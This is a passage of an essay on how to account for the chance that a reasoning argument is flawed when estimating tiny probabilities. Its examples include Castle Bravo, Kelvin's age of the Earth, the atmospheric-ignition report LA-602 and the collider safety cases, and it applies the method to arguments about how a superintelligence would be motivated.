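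In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. Most of these errors presumably didn't affect the conclusions. Michèle Nuijten and colleagues later checked psychology papers by computer, and reported in 2016 that about half contained a p-value (a common measure of statistical evidence) that didn't match the paper's other numbers. In about one paper in eight, the mismatch was large enough that it might have changed the conclusion.

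On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. The company withdrew three of them, about 0.4%, the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

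That is a lower bound on the share of manuscripts with mistakes, because it counts only what people found in a day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, and calls this normal in frontier mathematics. Adding them brings the share to about 2.4%. There were still only three withdrawals on 12 November, when Xena noted that none of the withdrawn papers had come with Lean code. About 45% of the 722 had it, so the three came from the roughly 400 papers without it, a rate of about 0.75%.

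These figures are low, but they come from a subject where arguments are unusually reliable. A mathematical proof doesn't need a theory or a model of the world, so it avoids most of the ways an argument can fail. It would be odd to trust an informal argument about a superintelligence's motives more than a mathematics paper.

The 14 repaired proofs were unsound as first written, but their theorems still held. P(not A) can count only fatal flaws, or it can count every flaw, with a lower probability for X given not A because many flawed arguments still have true conclusions. Counting only fatal flaws and also lowering the probability of X given not A, on the grounds that most flaws are harmless, would be a mistake because it applies the same discount twice.

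### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8.

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy by fusing deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. This one's solid fuel was a compound of deuterium and lithium, and its designers relied on neutrons to turn some of the lithium into tritium during the explosion. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium. They expected the other 60%, lithium-7, to be inert, according to Sonicbomb, an enthusiasts' site about nuclear tests. But The National Interest's *America’s Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People* explains that neutrons also split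 the lithium-7 into helium and tritium. The extra tritium fed the fusion.

Ord and colleagues class this as a model failure. The designers understood the nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion left out a reaction that turned out to supply most of the energy. Being certain of the theory did not prevent the error, because they misjudged which parts of it mattered.

J. Carson Mark, who led theoretical design at Los Alamos, speculated that the bomb could "go big". Sonicbomb reports that this meant up to 20% more than the calculated yield, or a little over 7 megatons instead of the predicted 6. A margin of this size covers errors in a model's inputs, such as how efficiently the lithium-6 burns, but not a missing reaction in more than half of the lithium.

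Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked Into Armageddon* reports that the people planning the test, too, relied on the predicted yield of about five megatons to position ships and observation posts, draw the exclusion zone and estimate where the fallout would go. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

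In February 1954, the chance of a yield above 10 megatons would have been close to zero according to the model. But that figure assumed that lithium-7 would do nothing in conditions that few experiments had produced, and it would have been more useful to ask how sure anyone could be of that. Even 98% would have been a confident answer, and the remaining 2% chance that the assumption was wrong would have mattered far more than anything in the model.

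### Kelvin and the age of the Earth

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out the age of the Earth in 1862 from the fact that mines get hotter with depth. He assumed that the Earth had started out hot all the way through and had then cooled as a rigid solid, losing heat only by conduction. In such a body the cooling begins at the surface and works its way inwards, so the temperature near the surface rises less and less steeply with depth as time passes. If the starting temperature is T₀, the rise per metre after a time *t* is

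$$G = \frac{T_0}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa t}} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi \kappa G^2}$$

where κ, the thermal diffusivity, measures how quickly temperature changes spread through rock. Kelvin took a starting temperature of about 3,900°C and a rise of 1°C for every 27 metres of depth, which makes the Earth about 98 million years old. Since he didn't know the inputs precisely, he allowed a wide range, which *Kelvin, Perry and the age of the earth* gives as 24 to 400 million years. Later he favoured the low end. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, more than ten times his upper limit.

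Kelvin's mathematics was correct. On his assumptions, an Earth as old as ours would warm with depth only about a seventh as fast as he thought it did.

Ord and colleagues class Kelvin's estimate as a theory failure because nobody in 1862 knew about radioactivity, which releases heat inside the Earth. England, Molnar and Richter argue that this usual explanation is wrong in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth* (2007). They put the known distribution of radioactivity into Kelvin's calculation and found that his conclusion still stood.

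This is because heat conducts through rock extremely slowly. After 100 million years, a rigid Earth would have cooled noticeably only in roughly its outer 100 kilometres, and heat from far below would hardly have begun to reach the surface. Freethought Blogs' *My Scientific American article on Kelvin and Darwin* (2021) quotes England and colleagues, who explain that a rigid Earth, "with or without radioactivity", loses its heat through a shallow layer that can sustain today's rate of heat loss for only a small fraction of the Earth's real age.

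Kelvin's mistake was to assume that the Earth's interior was rigid. John Perry, an engineer who had once been his assistant, pointed this out in *Nature* in January 1895, before anyone had discovered radioactivity. If material deep in the Earth can flow, it carries heat upwards far faster than conduction does. Heat from the whole interior then keeps reaching the layer near the surface, so the temperature there can still rise steeply with depth after billions of years. According to the engineer John Lienhard, Perry modelled the Earth as a solid shell about 30 miles thick around a well-stirred interior and got an age of two or three billion years.

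Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth* printed Kelvin's reply that there was no evidence that rock conducts heat better when it is hot. But American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* describes Perry's proposal as faster heat transfer "by convection or some other means", and convection doesn't require hot rock to be a better conductor. Kelvin had answered only one version of the objection, so the premise remained doubtful.

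England and colleagues have the better explanation, which places Kelvin's error in his model rather than in the theory behind it. The difference matters for estimating P(not A). Nobody in 1862 could have said much about the chance that physics was missing radioactivity, but any reader could see that the calculation assumed a rigid interior and question that assumption, as one reader eventually did.

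Kelvin also had a reason from outside his argument to doubt it, because geologists thought the Earth was far older. He kept to a low estimate for more than 50 years, although they almost unanimously disagreed with him. When an argument contradicts independent evidence, the chance that the argument is wrong goes up, even if nobody can find the mistake. Kelvin could have accepted this and still kept his mathematics unchanged.

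### Applying the method to itself

*Probing the Improbable* has small mistakes of its own. Besides attributing Kelvin's error to radioactivity, it says the lithium-7 in Castle Bravo decayed, when neutrons split it. Neither mistake affects the formula, but they raise the question of whether its argument might be flawed too.

Ord and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Suppose, they say, that there is a 90% chance that their argument is so flawed that people should take risk reports at face value. In their example the report's figure was one in a billion and the corrected one was one in a million. Someone who gives the correction only a 10% chance of being right should average the two:

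$$0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$$

The result is one in ten million, a tenth of the corrected figure but a hundred times the report's. With 99% doubt about the method, it would be about one in 90 million, or 11 times the report's figure. The corrected figure is so much larger than the report's that it dominates the average even with little weight. A person would have to be almost certain that the method was wrong to ignore the corrected figure.

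This reply works well against somewho rejects the method altogether, but less well against someone who accepts the formula and disputes the inputs. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, but the one in a thousand for each of the two unknown numbers was a guess. If each were one in 100,000, their product would be one in ten billion, and the report's one in a billion would be nearly right. So anyone defending a very low probability has to argue for very low inputs.

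### Arguments without error statistics

Forum comments have no journal retraction rate, and nobody has a failure rate for philosophical arguments about superintelligence. P(not A), the probability that the argument is wrong, still needs a value, because leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero.

A reasonable first step is to write down the argument, including its unstated premises. The division into theory, model and calculation fits informal arguments fairly well. The theory is usually a set of general claims, for instance that only an agent's existing goals can move it to act. The model is the assumption that the case at hand fits those claims, such as that a superintelligence would be an agent in this sense. The calculation is the reasoning from these to the conclusion. Judging by Castle Bravo and Kelvin, the model deserves the closest scrutiny, because people often simplify there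 without noticing.

The next step is then to estimate the probability of each premise, given that the earlier ones are true, and multiply the results. Four premises at 95% each come to about 81%, so the argument has a 19% chance of failing. Here the multiple-stage fallacy makes an argument look weaker than it is. A decent argument split into twenty premises at 95% each would seem to have only a 36% chance of being sound. The product should again be compared with a direct estimate of the chance that the whole argument is sound.

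One way to estimate P(not A) directly is to imagine drawing a ball from a bag of 100, five of them red. If drawing a red ball would be more surprising than hearing that a competent critic had found a fatal flaw in the argument, P(not A) is above 5%. Changing the number of red balls until the two seem equally surprising gives the estimate. Studies of overconfidence have found that people who feel certain are wrong more often than they expect, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

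Other evidence can correct an estimate of P(not A), the chance that the argument is wrong. Some of it comes from how hard people have tried to refute the argument. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate team try to show that the danger is real, and then having the two sides criticise each other repeatedly. An argument that has survived years of this deserves more trust than one that only sympathetic readers have examined. The reactions of informed people matter as well. If two out of ten competent people who have studied an argument reject it, anyone who puts P(not A) at 0.1% must be nearly certain that both are mistaken, and those two presumably think the same about the other eight.

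The argument that anyone able to seize property will seize it can also be tested on armies, whose behavior is known. Most armies could empty their country's banks, but few do. The argument may still be right about AIs, but its supporters then have to explain what makes AIs different, which adds another premise.

Famous failed arguments, such as von Neumann's and Kelvin's, are a poor basis for estimating how often arguments fail, because people remember them for having failed. Few people write about the thousands of perpetual motion machines that didn't work, as physicists had predicted. The famous failures can still show how an argument goes wrong and suggest where to look for mistakes.

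A person who is still unsure what P(not A) is should put the average of its possible values in the formula, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who is 90% sure that an argument's chance of failure is one in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20%, should use about 2%, almost all of which comes from the pessimistic case.

The commenter's "several strong theoretical arguments" depend on philosophical premises about which informed people disagree. A 5% chance that the arguments are wrong therefore seems generous to them, and 20% seems ordinary. For the outcome's overall probability to be one in a million, its probability if the arguments are wrong would have to be 1 in 50,000 under the 5% estimate or 1 in 200,000 under the 20% estimate.

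## The chance of the outcome if the argument is wrong

People both overestimate and underestimate the remaining probability, which is the chance of the outcome if the argument against it is wrong. Some learn that a proof was faulty and conclude that the outcome it ruled out is now likely, while others keep treating that outcome as impossible out of habit.

When an argument against X fails, people lose a reason to disbelieve X but gain no evidence for it, so they have to judge X by whatever else they know. The man who heard that his sister Maria was at a party in Leeds thought she was on a plane to Lisbon. If he learns that her flight was cancelled, he should probably believe the report, because people who say they saw someone at a party are usually right. The probability that she was there might then be 90%. If the report had put her at a party on the Moon, the probability would still be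 practically zero after he learned about the flight.

### Going back to an earlier credence

The simplest estimate of the outcome's probability if the argument is wrong is the probability a person gave it before hearing the argument. Someone might have given a one in a thousand chance that a superintelligence would respect property for moral reasons. If the arguments against this have a 5% chance of being wrong, its overall probability is 50 in a million, or 50 times the commenter's figure.

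This estimate can be too low if the earlier credence already made some allowance for the argument. Let *p* be the earlier credence in X and *a* the credence at that time that the argument was sound. If a sound argument would exclude X completely, all of *p* belongs to the cases in which the argument is unsound, so

$$P(X \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{p}{1-a}$$

To get the chance of the outcome if the argument is wrong, a person who already gave the argument an even chance of being sound should double their earlier credence in the outcome, and one who was already 90% sure of the argument should multiply it by ten. In the second case, the earlier credence was low largely because of the argument, so using it unchanged would count the argument twice.

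It is hard to imagine not knowing an argument one has believed for years. It can help to ask someone who has never heard it, or to look at what people thought before anyone proposed it. A physicist who came across Grete Hermann's objection in 1940 could have gone back to the opinion of hidden variables that was reasonable before von Neumann's proof. The example of gas molecules had made them seem quite possible, though Heisenberg had given physical reasons against them. These considerations would not have justified giving hidden variables a probability as low as one in a thousand.

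### How large the error must be

When an argument compares numbers, its safety margin gives a second estimate of the chance of X if the argument is wrong. The margin shows how large a mistake would have to be, and in which direction, for X to happen. A bridge that can carry ten times its heaviest load will stand despite most errors in the engineer's arithmetic.

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, when the United States was starting to develop the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It might heat the air so much that nitrogen nuclei would fuse, releasing energy that would heat the air around them, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). But nobody had measured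 how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. In 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument against ignition in a classified Los Alamos report, LA-602.

Their argument is a comparison of two rates. Hot air gains energy from fusion, and it loses energy because its electrons give off X-rays, which escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor", and it was above 1 at every temperature. It fell as the air got hotter, however. They found this "disquieting", and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their lowest value, "only about 1.6 just beyond a 10-MeV temperature". (Physicists often give temperatures in units of energy. Ten million electronvolts, or 10 MeV, is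 about 116 billion degrees Celsius.)

A margin of 1.6 is thin, since it would disappear if the true ratio of gains to losses were 60% higher than the calculated one. A rough formula turns a margin into a probability. Suppose that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and that a typical error, one standard deviation, is a factor of *k*. The chance of an error large enough to use up a margin *m* is

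$$P(\text{error} > m) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m}{\ln k}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations. If physicists were typically wrong by a factor of two about reactions nobody had measured, the chance of using up a margin of 1.6 would be about 25%. If they were typically wrong by a factor of 1.25, it would be just under 2%.

But the errors in LA-602 were unlikely to be centred on zero, because it deliberately exaggerated the danger. LA-602 assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, and that every fusion would release 17.7 MeV, which it took to be the maximum available. Most corrections to these inputs would therefore lower the estimated danger. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure such reactions. Wiescher and Langanke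 report that fusion turned out to be less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

Ignition also needed a second margin to fail, which was much larger than the first and attracted less attention. The ratio falls to 1.6 only in air at more than 100 billion degrees, while a bomb heats air to some millions of degrees. To stop the fusion energy from leaking away, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres to that temperature. This takes more than a million times the energy of the first bomb, and LA-602 estimated that at most 1% of a bomb's energy would be available for this. The shortfall was therefore a factor of about 100 million.

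Even with a typical error of a factor of ten, the formula gives only a one in a billion chance of being wrong by a factor of a million, but a bell curve is unreliable that far from its center. The formula also covers only errors in the inputs, and a missing process, like the lithium-7 reaction in Castle Bravo, is an error in the model. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for this kind of error at the end of their report, where they mentioned a distant possibility that the air could burn in some less simple way and asked for further work.

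Even so, a large margin gives some protection against missing processes, because a missing process would have to be big enough to fill the gap. The one in Castle Bravo made the bomb about two and a half times as powerful as predicted. An error of that size would exceed a margin of 1.6 but barely reduce a margin of 100 million.

Physicists checked the argument at least twice more. The journalist Horgan's (2023) *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* includes a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, who says that Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the calculation from first principles in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test. The group reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that a runaway reaction on Earth would require 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain and a bomb hundreds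 of thousands of times as powerful as the largest ever built.

### Compton's three in a million

People often say that the scientists of the Manhattan Project calculated a three in a million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took Teller's worry to Arthur Compton, the head of the project's Chicago laboratory. The novelist Pearl S. Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and "Calculation proved the figures slightly less".

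So three in a million was the most risk Compton would accept, but in 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited this limit in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as the estimated risk. Horgan's article gives the odds Compton calculated as slightly less than "one in three million", which is about a ninth of Buck's figure and looks like a slip.

I doubt that anyone calculated the risk that Buck's last sentence puts just under the limit. LA-602 compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no probability of disaster, and such an argument doesn't naturally produce one. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton recalls in his own book, *Atomic Quest*, only that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were necessary. Perhaps Compton told Buck about his limit and added that the calculations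 had come out on the safe side, and she combined the two statements.

Bethe answered Dudley in the *Bulletin* that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He was right in the sense that the laws of physics either allow air to burn this way or don't. But a credence describes what a person knows, and in 1942 nobody knew how readily nitrogen fuses. Bethe had been more cautious when he told a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as *Time* reported. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the time Horgan interviewed him, and played down how much effort and concern there had been.

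### Theories nobody has thought of

Many arguments have no margin to measure. An argument about what could motivate a superintelligence doesn't come out at 1.6. In such cases one can ask which rival theories might be true if the argument's theory is false, and how likely X would be under each. If the rivals are T₁, T₂ and so on, then

$$P(X \mid \text{not } A) = \sum_i P(X \mid T_i)\,P(T_i \mid \text{not } A) + P(X \mid \text{other})\,P(\text{other} \mid \text{not } A)$$

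Suppose there are two known rival theories, each with a 30% chance of being true if the argument is wrong. X has a 1% chance under one and no chance under the other, so together they contribute 0.3% to the chance of X. The remaining 40% goes to "other", which covers every theory that nobody has listed. If X has a 5% chance there, "other" contributes 2%, nearly seven times as much as the two theories people can examine.

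The philosopher Abner Shimony drew attention to this term in 1970 and called it the catch-all hypothesis. It is the possibility that none of the listed theories is true. Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true, but nobody can say what that is. Scientists can use Newton's theory to calculate where Mars should be tonight, but they can't do that with a theory nobody has thought of. Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, suggested in 1990 that scientists could avoid the problem by comparing the listed theories only with one another, since the catch-all then cancels out. That works for choosing the best theory on the list, but it can't show how likely it is that all of them are false.

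Kyle Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that the catch-all, the possibility that the truth is a theory nobody has thought of, deserves a lot of probability. In his view, scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and that later scientists accepted. For example, Charles Darwin proposed that every part of a parent's body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and produce a similar part in the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered the possibility that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same inherited material.

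Critics such as Michael Devitt reply that scientific methods have improved, so past failures of imagination are a poor guide to present ones. This reply is more convincing for a mature science, where thousands of people test one another's ideas, than for a subject with few researchers and no experiments. Stanford applies his argument mainly to fundamental theories about things far from everyday experience, where people have to reason by eliminating the alternatives they can think of. Theories about the motives of a superintelligence are a clear example.

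A more encouraging idea is that when good people have searched for an alternative for years and found none, there may be none to find. Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger turned this into a theorem in *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015). Their motivating example was string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces of nature that physicists have not been able to test directly. They prove that a failed search raises the probability of a theory, under these conditions:

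- Nobody knows how many adequate alternatives exist, and there might be few or many.
- The more alternatives there are, the more likely it is that a search finds one.
- The more alternatives there are, the less likely it is that the theory is right.
- The failed search bears on the theory only through the number of alternatives.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of how many alternatives there are.

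The theorem doesn't specify how much the probability rises, and the rise may be tiny. Suppose a theory is equally likely to have no alternatives or several. If a search would miss existing alternatives half the time, a failed search raises the chance that there are none from 50% to 67%. If the problem is so hard that a search would miss them 95% of the time, the chance rises only to 51%. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger accept that scientists may fail to find alternatives because a problem is hard, and that other evidence, such as a field's record of success with similar theories, has to show that it isn't too hard. The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, objects to their use of the word "confirm". In the Bayesian sense it covers any increase in probability, however small, while most people take it to mean strong evidence.

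The conditions can also fail. Someone who is certain that there are infinitely many alternatives learns nothing from failing to find one. The fourth condition is doubtful if researchers stop looking for alternatives because the theory is fashionable, or if they get jobs by working on it. Von Neumann's theorem discouraged people from looking for hidden-variable theories, so the lack of such theories in 1950 was weak evidence that none could work.

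None of this gives a number for the catch-all, so the best option there is to use the credence one would hold without any of the listed theories. The list does help identify answers that are too low. If even one respectable rival theory would make X quite likely, the chance of X if the argument is wrong can't be much lower than that rival's share of the probability.

### The collider cases

Safety studies of particle colliders had to deal with most of these problems. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory makes atomic nuclei collide at close to the speed of light. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it would create strangelets, which are clumps of hypothetical matter containing strange quarks. If this matter were more stable than ordinary nuclei, a negatively charged strangelet could attract nuclei and convert them one after another until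 nothing else was left of the Earth.

The Moon has survived billions of years of similar collisions caused by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. This is the usual reassurance, but a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it might pass through the Moon without reacting, whereas two beams that meet head-on can leave debris almost at rest. In 1999 Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow the resulting strangelets, and newly forming stars would absorb them. If such strangelets destroyed stars, astronomers would see more stellar explosions than they do. From this, the three physicists put the risk from RHIC below two in a billion per year.

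Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{30} \approx 0.3\%$$

which is more than a million times the estimated risk. Most such errors wouldn't mean that RHIC was dangerous, so 0.3% isn't the chance of disaster. But it does mean that two in a billion can't be the chance of disaster either, unless the remaining probability is below about one in 1.5 million.

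The safety case did contain a mistake, in its reasoning rather than its arithmetic. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. If cosmic accidents had destroyed 999 out of every 1,000 inhabited planets, the people on the remaining one would still find that their planet had survived for billions of years, and might conclude that such accidents were rare.

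Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date of the Earth's formation. If accidents regularly wiped out whole regions of space, most observers should find themselves on planets that formed early, before the accidents reached them. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late, so such accidents must be rare. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, a lower figure than the original argument had given. The flaw in that argument had removed a reason for confidence without making disaster more likely.

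Tegmark and Bostrom's repair may also be flawed. The physicist Adrian Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that it contained "a fundamental error", because the Earth's formation date can't limit the rate of every kind of catastrophe. Tegmark and Bostrom had included hostile robots that colonise space, for instance, and Kent thought these would sooner attack existing planets than wait for new ones to form. He also questioned the step from natural accidents to accelerators. It relied on a finding that accelerators carry less than a thousandth of the natural risk, but on more cautious assumptions the finding supports only a tenth, which alone would make the limit 100 times weaker.

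The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was that it would create microscopic black holes. This could happen only if gravity were far stronger at very short distances than physicists have observed, for instance because space has extra dimensions. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined the danger in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). They gave three arguments, each assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

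They first argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which several different theories predict. If that is wrong and the black holes are stable, they should keep the electric charge of the particles that formed them. Cosmic rays would have been making charged black holes above the Earth for billions of years, and their charge would have made them stop inside it. The Earth's survival shows that these charged black holes are harmless. The LHC could be dangerous only if black holes lose their charge quickly, so that the fast ones made by cosmic rays fly straight through the planet while slow ones from the collider stay inside.

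The third argument covers the case in which black holes are both stable and neutral. If the extra dimensions are smaller than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Earth will last. If they are larger, black holes made by cosmic rays would quickly destroy white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs billions of years old. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the LHC, explains that neutron stars, though denser still, couldn't settle the question because their magnetic fields may slow cosmic rays to below the energy of LHC collisions. White dwarfs can have strong fields too, but Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, age and magnetic field.

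If A₁, A₂ and A₃ stand for the soundness of the three arguments, the chance that all of them fail is

$$P(\text{not } A_1)\;P(\text{not } A_2 \mid \text{not } A_1)\;P(\text{not } A_3 \mid \text{not } A_1, \text{not } A_2)$$

This case is unusually strong because the charge argument becomes stronger if the evaporation argument is wrong. Black holes evaporate and lose charge through closely related quantum effects. A disaster would require the effects behind evaporation to be absent and black holes to lose their charge some other way. Tegmark and Bostrom's objection also doesn't apply to the white dwarfs, since people on Earth would still be here to notice distant stars disappearing.

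Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a number. Ord and colleagues tried to work out what the remaining probability would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster can't exceed 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in ten million. They then supposed, generously in their view, that the safety case had only a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong:

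$$P(X \mid \text{not } A) \le \frac{1.5 \times 10^{-7}}{10^{-4}} = 0.15\%$$

Every input here is open to dispute, and Ord and colleagues call the numbers illustrative. A limit of one expected death would lower the bound to 0.00015%, and counting future generations would lower it further. Ord and colleagues also thought it too bold to put the remaining probability below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They were right to ask for one, but Giddings and Mangano had already supplied a good part of it. If the safety case is unsound because of an error about white dwarfs, black holes still evaporate, so most ways for the case to be wrong don't lead to disaster. The LHC has since run for years without destroying the Earth, although by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning we should be careful about taking comfort from that.

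### Arguments that fail together

Suppose there are three arguments against X, each of which would rule it out on its own and has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Adding arguments is then an easy way to reach a low probability, and six would bring it to one in a million.

Arguments on the same subject often rest on the same premises, however, and a false premise can then bring all of them down at once. Suppose that one premise common to all three has a 2% chance of being false. To keep each argument's total chance of failure at 10%, its own separate chance of failure *q*, given that the common premise is true, has to satisfy 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, which makes it about 8.2%. The chance that all three fail is

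$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^3 \approx 2.05\%$$

This is about 20 times the answer for independent arguments, and nearly all of it comes from the common premise. A fourth argument with the same premise would lower the total only to about 2.00%. A fourth argument that doesn't use the premise, and fails 10% of the time independently of the others, would lower it to about 0.2%. So one argument that avoids the premise can lower the total more than any number of further arguments that share it.

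The arguments for collider safety that relied on the Earth's survival all assumed that survival shows disasters to be rare. Nobody could have found the flaw in that premise by comparing the arguments with each other. Arguments can also fail together without sharing a written premise, for instance because the same people wrote them or because everyone involved hoped for the same answer.

To check whether several arguments could fail together, a person can list the premises of each one, cross out one premise at a time and see which arguments still hold. If every argument depends on the same premise, the chance that they all fail is at least the chance that this premise is false. For example, if all of the LessWrong commenter's arguments assume the same account of what a goal is, and that account has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least 2%, however many there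 are. The chance of the outcome if they all fail would then have to be 1 in 20,000 or less for the total to be as low as one in a million.

### Two objections

Doubt about an argument can barely lower a probability that is already near zero. This answers the objection that such doubt should be as likely to lower a probability as to raise it.

Doubt about a small probability usually raises it, even when the estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Suppose an expert puts the chance of an accident at one in a million, and the right figure is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of ten in a million and 0.1 in a million is about five in a million. The objection is stronger when the expert has used worst-case inputs, as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did, because corrections to the inputs will then mostly lower the estimate. But worst-case inputs don't offset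 the chance that the whole model is wrong.

Another objection is that the method leads to absurd conclusions. Any argument that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world has some chance of being flawed, so if a tiny probability of a vast loss is enough to forbid an action, people would never be allowed to drop a pencil.

Ord and colleagues reply that nobody can name a plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so it seems just as likely that *not* dropping it would do so. What matters for the decision is the difference between the two risks,

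$$P(X \mid \text{drop}) - P(X \mid \text{don't drop})$$

and with nothing to favour either side, the difference is zero. This doesn't require either probability to be zero.

The reply works for pencils, but it depends on what counts as a plausible mechanism, and anyone can make one up. Someone might say that the noise of the pencil will wake a monster under the floor. Someone else could just as easily imagine a monster that wakes unless it hears a pencil drop, so the two stories cancel out. Strangelets were different, because physicists had proposed strange matter for independent reasons, and the theories that made it dangerous implied that the danger came from running a collider, not from leaving it off.

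## How often very confident judgements fail

Someone who wants a tiny probability can usually get one by choosing small enough guesses for the chance that the argument is wrong and for the remaining probability. We can check the result against how often people who were this sure in the past turned out to be wrong. There is plenty of evidence about judgements at 10% and some about judgements at 1%. Below one in a thousand there is little, and most of it comes from quizzes and laboratories.

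### Odds of a million to one

In a series of experiments in 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people two-choice questions, such as which of two causes of death is more common in the United States, and had them give the odds that their answer was right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81 to 88% of the time. When they gave a million to one, they were right 90 to 96% of the time, so even at best they were wrong 40,000 times as often as those odds imply. Many were willing to bet money on their odds.

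Between these two groups of answers, the odds people gave rose by a factor of 1,000, but their error rate only about halved. People were more accurate when they felt surer, but by much less than the higher odds implied.

Quizzes may exaggerate the problem, because people who write them like questions with surprising answers, and other experiments have found that people are underconfident on easy questions. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes a tendency to overestimate the chance of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. Part of the reason is that when the true probability is nearly 0, a careless estimate can be much too high but only slightly too low. So a person who says 1% may well be too cautious, but someone who says one in a million has already overcome any reluctance to use extreme numbers.

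Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, however, show little or no overconfidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. They make many similar judgements and regularly find out whether they were right. People who predict the motives of a superintelligence have had no such practice.

### Experts who said never

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts of political and economic events, and published the results in 2005. A review of his later book, *Superforecasting*, counts 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15% of the events that the experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

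In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each expert rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, for example whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. An expert who thought an outcome had a 4% chance would probably have rated it 0. Rounding could therefore explain a failure rate of up to about 5%, but not 15%.

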